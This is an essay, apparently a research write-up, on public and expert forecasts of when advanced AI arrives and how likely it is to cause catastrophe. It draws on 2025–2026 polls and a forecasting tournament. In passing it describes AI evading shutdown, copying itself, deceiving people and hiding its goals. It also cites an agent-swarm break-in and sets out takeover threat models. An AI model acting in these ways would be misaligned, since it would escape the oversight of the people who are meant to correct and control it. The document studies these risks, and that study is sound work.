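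Low familiarity with AI makes such effects more likely. In the summer of 2026, researchers at Rutgers University asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 2026). Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Public First found similarly weak knowledge in 2023. Only 54% of its respondents believed AI could play chess at a human level, although a computer had beaten the world champion a quarter of a century earlier, and 29% thought the most advanced AI was closest in intelligence to a human adult.

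However, knowing little about AI does not clearly bias people's predictions toward earlier or later dates. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people who knew little about current AI were less likely to think that expert-level AI would ever be developed. Lack of knowledge probably makes people's answers depend more on the question's wording and the options offered.

The sponsor's campaign for a pause may also have influenced the results. Respondents read that several companies were working on expert-level AI and that, according to many researchers, superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. But few respondents agreed that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so they were not just repeating what they had read. Public First's 2024 report, whose foreword argues that the United States must stay at the frontier of AI, also found that a large share of people thought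 human-level AI had arrived. Sponsorship probably affected which questions were asked and how the results were described more than it affected the dates respondents gave.

The most plausible explanation for the contradiction is that people judge how impressive AI seems when asked about it being "as smart as a human", but think of what could go wrong when asked about eight-hour software tasks. The gap between AI researchers' dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour may have a similar cause. Pollsters could test this by randomly splitting a sample in two and asking each half a different question.

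### Experts expect more and like it better

The best comparison of expert and public attitudes comes from two surveys that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had presented or published work at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The table shows the share who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years, as reported by Stanford HAI.

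| Effect on | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Schools | 61% | 24% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The gap was just as wide when Pew asked people how AI would affect them personally. In an interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Pew's Eileen Yam discussed results showing that 76% of experts expected to benefit, compared with 24% of the public. Another 43% of the public expected AI to harm them. Still, more of the public thought people were understating how big a deal AI was (36%) than overstating it (21%).

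Most of the public (64%) expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in 20 years' time, compared with 39% of experts. But experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer truck drivers (62% to 33%), perhaps because they were more confident in self-driving vehicles.

People who choose a career in AI probably thought well of it from the start, so their expertise may not be what makes them optimistic. Among the experts, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected a positive future. Women in the general public were also more wary than men, though by a smaller margin. Pew asked whether AI's effects would be good, not when they would come, so its results can't show whether a belief in faster progress made the experts more hopeful.

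### How opinion changed in 2026

American opinion of AI was worse in 2026 than in 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. But Gallup had recorded 40% in 2023, so opinion had returned to roughly its 2023 level after two better years.

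Pollsters get quite different levels of pessimism depending on whether they offer a middle answer. The last column below leaves out everyone who did not take a side.

| Poll | When in 2026 | Asked about | Negative | Positive | Negative share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March | the country over ten years | 42% | 17% | 71% |
| Quinnipiac | March | daily life | 55% | 34% | 62% |
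| Gallup | 2026 | society | 39% | 9% | 81% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September | society now | 39% | 11% | 78% |

Gallup's figure was 39% and Quinnipiac's was 55%, but Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Among those who took a side, Gallup's respondents were more negative than Quinnipiac's. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 32% of 1,330 citizens chose a similar middle answer. The same respondents made an exception for medical research, where 57% expected AI to have a positive effect.

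Opinion of AI has worsened most among young adults. Gallup found that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 thought it did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) found that 53% of that age group expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 32% of people aged 65 and over. Worry about finding work is a more likely cause than young people's greater use of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, Gen Z, the youngest generation, was the most likely to expect fewer job opportunities, at 81%. In the Annenberg poll, heavy users of AI were less negative (34%) than people who did not use it (46%).

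The Hugging Face break-in and AI company leaders' calls for slower development gave people new reasons to worry in the summer and autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed news of those calls. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but chance alone could easily produce a three-point change with samples of that size.

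Even so, loss of control had become a common worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans polled in mid-September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In an Associated Press-NORC poll released on 8 October, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers. All these polls came before METR's report on Anthropic, the Riemann proof and the warnings by Christiano and Wang in November.

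### Other countries

People in many other countries expect large changes soon and like the prospect better than Americans do. Stanford HAI reports that in a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 67% agreed that AI products and services would profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years. That was up from 60% in 2022, although the list of countries had changed. The share was above 80% in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore.

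Only 11% of them said it was very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, and 56% said it was not likely. A profound change to daily life could therefore mean something much smaller than transformative AI, such as a better phone or a different way of searching the internet.

Across the 30 countries, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but 52% said AI products made them nervous. Opinion had improved since 2022 even in some fairly sceptical countries, by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France. In India, the share made nervous by AI products rose by 14 points in a year.

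Trust in government may explain part of the difference between countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in the survey, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. People who expect rapid change will probably fear it less if they think someone competent is in charge. Ipsos did this survey before American opinion became more negative in 2026, so it can't show whether the same has happened in other countries.

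### Do people want AI slowed down?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and they thought so before the incidents of 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents in a February survey chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". YouGov (2026) reported 71% for "too fast" in May. The October AP-NORC poll found 64%, with 27% choosing "about right" and 8% "too slow". The Pew and AP-NORC polls are not strictly comparable, because Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Still, there is no sign that the summer's incidents increased the share who think AI is moving too fast.

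Polls find support for slowing AI development, which is a separate question from whether people think it is moving too fast. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. The CBS News poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, and 73% supported slow and heavily regulated development.

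Support for caution depends heavily on the alternative the question offers. In May 2025 an Axios Harris poll found that 77% of Americans wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) treated this as a view about speed, but anyone who wanted AI to work properly would have found that statement hard to reject.

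Mentioning China has the opposite effect. In 2024 Public First asked respondents to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if doing so let countries like China take the lead. Staying at the frontier won by 43% to 35%. In September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and safety won by 73% to 23%. Opinion probably shifted in those two years, but Reuters/Ipsos also did not tell respondents that choosing safety might mean falling behind.

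### Do people who expect AI soon worry more?

These polls report when people expect advanced AI separately from how much they worry about it, so they give only indirect evidence on whether the same people expect it soon and worry about it. The most relevant evidence comes from a Bryson Gillette poll that tested respondents with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among those who got at least 12 right, 86% thought expert-level AI would be developed, and 67% thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. Among those who got seven or fewer right, the figures were 59% and 30%. In the high-scoring group, 71% wanted AI companies either to stop until they could show that expert-level AI was safe or never to build it, compared with 45% in the low-scoring group.

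So the people who most expected advanced AI were also the most worried about it, but the comparison covers whether advanced AI will arrive, not how soon. The test may also have partly measured worry. To get full marks, respondents had to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and someone who distrusts AI is more likely to guess those answers correctly.

Quinnipiac's results suggest that speed is only part of what worries people about AI. In its March poll, 51% of Republicans and 50% of independents said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, compared with 42% of independents. If speed were the main source of concern, the two groups should have been about equally concerned. These figures don't show how many people expect AGI soon, since someone can be surprised by AI's pace without expecting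 that.

Among the general public, expecting more from AI seems to go with more worry, but people who work in the field tend to expect more and worry less. LEAP's experts expected faster progress than the public did, and Pew's experts were far more hopeful about AI's effects. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 52% of those working in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development.

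Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque who answered the AP-NORC poll, expected AI to keep progressing rapidly but said "the speed doesn't really bother me". She did think AI might make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections.

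## Does expecting it soon explain who expects catastrophe?

A person's P(doom) is their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It depends on two other probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

This assumes that weaker AI could not cause the catastrophe. For a fixed deadline such as 2100, someone who expects powerful AI late has a smaller first factor, and so a lower P(doom), than someone who expects it sooner and thinks it equally dangerous. The second factor may also depend on the date, since people who build powerful AI in 2028 will have had less time to learn to control it than people who build it in 2060. If p(t) is the chance that powerful AI arrives in year t and r(t) is the risk of catastrophe if it does, P(doom) is the sum of p(t) × r(t) over all years up to the deadline.

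The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did a calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave a 65% chance that advanced AI able to plan strategically would be feasible by 2070. He multiplied this by five more probabilities, including a 40% chance that *alignment* (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) would be much harder than building a misaligned system that people would still want to use. The result was about a 5% chance of catastrophe, which he later raised to more than 10%. The original 5% would have been 8% if he had been certain that such AI would be feasible by 2070, and 13% if he had been certain that alignment would be that hard.

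### Risk estimates from the 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose short-range forecasts appear above, also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these medians:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
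| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the risk was about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups' expectations about AI progress were much closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the experts expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to extinction from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which should depend much less on when advanced AI arrives. Some of the gap may therefore reflect different views of how fragile civilisation is in general.

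In 80,000 Hours' *#200*, Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, correctly gave 6% and 1% as the chance of extinction from any cause, but later in the interview he gave them as the AI figures.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the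 project.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. They argued on a private forum and in regular one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read essays making the case for AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

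| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

The final medians differ by a factor of 167, and the means, 23.8% and 0.46%, differ by a factor of 52. Both ratios exaggerate how much experts in general disagree, because the organisers chose people with strongly opposed views.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed the change to the growing political and public reaction to AI since the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. One of them halved an estimate of 60% partly for this reason. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, although a person can summarise an argument without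 appreciating how strong it is.

### What would change their minds by 2030?

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. The organisers chose 33 for forecasts that took about ten minutes each and four for forecasts that took about an hour each. Participants estimated the chance that each event would happen, usually by 2030, and the risk if it did.

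A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as informative. In one example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if not, it falls to 15.7%. The size of a change from an old estimate p to a new one q is

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The crux's score is the average of D over its two possible answers, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each answer is. This is about 2% of the score for a question whose answer would reveal with certainty whether the catastrophe would happen. Few of the real questions scored higher for the typical participant in either group.

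Near-term progress in AI was not where the groups disagreed most, as these median probabilities show:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches an advanced programming milestone | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
| Most people who have studied it accept a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 5% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% |
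| The US government requires testing before AI is deployed | 80% | 10% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |

The sceptics were slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about programming and mathematics. The two groups differed most on dangerous behaviour and the government's response. Faster American economic growth, often discussed as a sign of transformative AI, would not have changed the median member's estimate of the risk in either group.

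The last event in the table was the best shared crux. It would happen if METR or a similar organisation concluded that leading models could do all three things outside a test. One typical pair of participants started 22.7 percentage points apart, at 0.2% and 22.9%. If testers reached that conclusion, both would become more worried, but the concerned participant would react more strongly, and the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If they did not, it would narrow to 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives the event a 22% chance, so the expected gap is

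0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

The answer to the best question anyone found would therefore be expected to close only about one point of a 23-point gap by the end of the decade.

### How much of the gap can dates explain?

Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave it 88%, so the chance of arrival explains none of the gap between the groups' estimates of catastrophe risk. Dividing each group's risk estimate by the chance it gave of powerful AI arriving puts the risk if powerful AI does arrive at 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

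Those answers don't show when in the century each group expects powerful AI, but their forecasts of economic growth show a large disagreement about timing. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. When participants assumed that such growth would happen, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 26% and the sceptics' was 0.5%. That is still a 52-fold gap, compared with 250-fold at the start of the project.

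Timing matters most for a later milestone. Participants named the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said "never". If displacement has the same chance of happening every year, and m is the number of years from 2023 to the median date, the chance that it happens by 2100 is

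1 − 2^(−77/m).

This gives a 91% chance of displacement for the concerned group and 12% for the sceptics, roughly an eightfold difference. If displacement happened, the risk of catastrophe would be about 22% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's dates and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 0.12% to about 0.9%, still far below the concerned group's 20%.

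The result depends on assuming a constant chance. If the sceptics gave displacement by 2100 only a 0.5% chance, timing could explain the whole gap. But the question is about power as well as capability. Someone who expects people to keep control of very capable AI will also give a late date, so part of the eightfold difference may reflect disagreement about control.

The groups seemed to agree much more when the organisers asked about the next thousand years. This question covered a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

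| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Karger told 80,000 Hours that both groups were concerned about AI but had "strong disagreements about the timing of that concern". The table supports him for these outcomes. But the organisers had widened the list of outcomes as well as the period, and the wider list narrowed the gap between the groups more. For the period before 2100, the wider list alone reduces the gap from 167-fold to less than fivefold. Extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3-fold, as the concerned group puts the chance of at least one bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%.

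The groups also worried about different disasters. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried about people misusing AI in ways that made life much worse, giving this a 4% chance compared with the concerned group's 2%.

### What AI researchers say about the danger

AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Because the question assumes arrival, it measures how good or bad researchers expect the effects of HLMI to be, separately from whether they expect it to arrive. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%.

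Each respondent also got one of three questions that asked directly about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. On the question that specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, 51% did. That share should have been lower, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so respondents were probably not giving precise estimates they had worked out beforehand.

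The change between surveys is more informative. From 2022 to 2023, researchers' forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability they gave to extremely bad effects fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. If expecting HLMI sooner made researchers much more afraid of catastrophe, those probabilities should have risen. The two surveys had different respondents, and greater public attention to safety in 2023 may have reassured some of them, so the comparison doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

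Severin Field looked for other explanations in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Their answers clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

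Field's result suggests that some experts are calm because they don't know the safety arguments. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already find AI frightening are more likely to read about why it might be dangerous. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence, because the sceptics spent weeks studying the arguments and hardly changed their estimates. They may have been unusually hard to persuade, though, because the organisers chose them for their low estimates and good explanations. An AI researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might react differently to the arguments.

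Many researchers think that people who worry about AI's risks are the ones who lack knowledge. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 55% of the 671 people asked attributed concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The paper also gives some support to Field's distinction between tools and agents. Respondents judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043, and the only trait with a median answer below an even chance was taking actions to gain power.

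### Four combinations of date and risk

If expected dates determined how worried people were, those who expect powerful AI soon would be alarmed and everyone else would be calm. People have held all four possible combinations of views:

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | Daniel Kokotajlo (2024): 50% chance of AGI by 2027, and a 70% chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity. Dario Amodei (2025): AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years, and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Yann LeCun: human-level AI in several years to a decade (2024), and "zero concerns" about human extinction (2026) |
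| Late | Stuart Russell (2019): superhuman AI perhaps 80 years away, and a serious danger of losing control. AI Impacts respondents (2022): HLMI by 2060, and a mean 14% chance of extremely bad effects | Andrew Ng (2015): worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The 11 sceptics (2023): displacement of humans by 2450, and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 |

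The table shows that the combinations are possible, but not how common each is. In a larger and more representative group, how soon people expect transformative AI could still be related to how much they worry about catastrophe.

Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, thought the problem was too far off to worry about. Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who signed the pause letter, rejects that reasoning. He says that if an advanced alien civilisation announced it would arrive in 50 years, nobody would wait until it landed to prepare. LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build AI with goals and limits that keep it safe. His lack of concern therefore does not depend on advanced AI being far off.

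### How hard is alignment?

The concerned group's estimates depended heavily on whether alignment would be solved. If researchers found a solution in principle that most people who had studied it accepted, the group's median estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%.

Several sceptics argued that only a small share of the goals an AI might have would require killing everyone. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus for anonymity, put the chance that an AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other sceptics would consider that high. Others said that AI trained on human data would probably pick up human values, or that deception and violence would have greater downsides for an AI than cooperation.

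The concerned participants replied that an AI could kill people without having that as its ultimate goal. An AI trying to complete a huge project might use the land and energy that people need to live, or remove people because they could switch it off. Limiting its goal would not necessarily help, since even a modest goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no interference. Good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour later, because an AI may learn to imitate what people want without adopting it as a goal. Neither group could settle the disagreement by experiment in 2023, because no AI was then capable enough to pose the threat.

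The sceptics also doubted that even a hostile AI could kill everyone, because people live in so many remote places. Both groups therefore estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the other group, so the possibility of a few survivors explains only some of the gap.

### Would society respond in time?

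Many sceptics expected people to notice dangerous behaviour early and restrict or shut down the systems responsible. The sceptics' median estimate was about a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but never be widely used, because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The concerned group's median was 4%. They thought competition between companies and countries would push everyone to use it.

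The concerned group nevertheless expected far more regulation in the near term than the sceptics did. They gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require testing before deployment, while the sceptics gave 10%. Perhaps the concerned group thought AI would soon alarm politicians into acting, but that the action would be inadequate. Some sceptics may have expected little regulation because they expected little to go wrong by 2030.

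### Who has to prove what?

The groups also started from different assumptions about what needs explaining. Most sceptics thought extinction would require a long chain of events. Someone has to build an extremely capable AI, it has to develop dangerous goals, people have to fail to stop it, and it has to be able to kill everyone. If a catastrophe needs five steps and each has a 25% chance, the chance of all five happening is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

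Many concerned participants applied the same reasoning to survival. They thought it would require researchers to solve alignment, companies to use the solution and governments to stop reckless competitors from ignoring it. If each step has a 93% chance of success, humanity's chance of survival is 0.93³, or about 80%, which leaves a 20% risk even though each step is likely to go well. These invented numbers roughly reproduce the two groups' estimates.

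Both calculations can be misleading because the steps are not independent. An AI intelligent enough to hide its goals is also more likely to defeat attempts to stop it, so multiplying separate probabilities can make catastrophe seem too unlikely. Similarly, a government that takes alignment seriously enough to fund it is more likely to enforce the solution.

The sceptics preferred to reason from how slowly the world usually changes and distrusted theories with many steps. The concerned group thought history was a poor guide to something so new, except perhaps for the extinction of many species after humans arrived. These habits of reasoning can also affect timelines. Someone who distrusts dramatic predictions might expect transformative AI to arrive late and pose little risk, without either belief causing the other.

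### Does arriving sooner make AI more dangerous?

The strongest argument for a connection is that an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety work. At least one concerned participant estimated the size of this effect. Xander, another alias, started from a risk of 35% and added 10 percentage points for the shorter timelines that would follow if testers found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. The group's answers about a pause suggest a larger effect. Its median estimate of the risk was 9% if countries enforced an international halt to AI development for at least six months, and about 22% if they did not. But much of that difference may come from what such an agreement would reveal about governments' ability to cooperate, rather than from the extra months.

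If every ten years of preparation halved the risk, someone who expects powerful AI in 3 years should put the risk four times as high as someone who expects it in 23 years, other things being equal. A fourfold difference would be very important for policy, but a 167-fold gap would require dates 10 × log₂(167), or about 74, years apart. Both groups in the collaboration gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving within 77 years, so their typical dates can hardly have been that far apart.

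More time might also bring new dangers. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought short timelines and a slow takeoff would be safest. He argued that coordination might be easier sooner, and that a later breakthrough could cause a more sudden jump in capabilities because more chips would be available. That danger could be real even though OpenAI benefits from an argument for building AGI soon. The argument is weaker if companies respond to faster progress by buying more chips.

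Researchers disagree about whether faster progress is bad. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. Ten of the 22 participants in the collaboration thought that growth above 15% before 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some of the eight reasoned that people would have to control powerful AI well to get so much useful work out of it.

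### Did the events of 2026 move sceptics?

The 2023 forecasts suggest how the sceptics should have reacted to later events. The Riemann proof appears to satisfy the question about solving novel mathematical problems, but neither group saw mathematical ability as much of a warning sign. The median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's estimate was slightly lower if AI solved them, at 20% instead of 24%.

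The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to what the sceptics said would worry them. One question was whether developers would disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, which included hacking on its own initiative. If this happened, the median sceptic's estimate would be 0.2%. It is debatable whether stopping a swarm of agents counts as disabling the system behind them. The sceptics' estimate would rise to 1% if AI were found to be able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but a successful attack on one company does not show that AI can do all three.

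But people may not react as they predict. In 2023 several concerned participants expected new AI policies to change their estimates little, then lowered those estimates because politicians had begun to pay attention. An actual attack could likewise have shaken the sceptics more than a hypothetical one. Asking the same 22 people again would be the best way to find out.

The better-known sceptics changed their timelines more visibly than their views of the danger. Ege Erdil and Dwarkesh Patel both moved their forecasts earlier. Three months after the Hugging Face break-in, LeCun said he had no concerns about extinction. These are only a few people, but they show that someone can become more impressed by AI, or learn of a serious incident, without becoming much more afraid.

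What people learn from a warning also depends on whether they trust the person giving it. Paul Christiano was one of five alignment researchers named in a 2023 question about whether at least three of them would, by 2030, halve their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. For the concerned group, this was the most informative of the questions due to be settled by then. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said the result would not change their estimates. Gus said that such researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that if they could not convince him now, he was not sure he should follow them when they changed their minds. When Christiano warned in November 2026 of a high risk of AI takeover, people like Gus had little reason to react as strongly as those who already trusted him.
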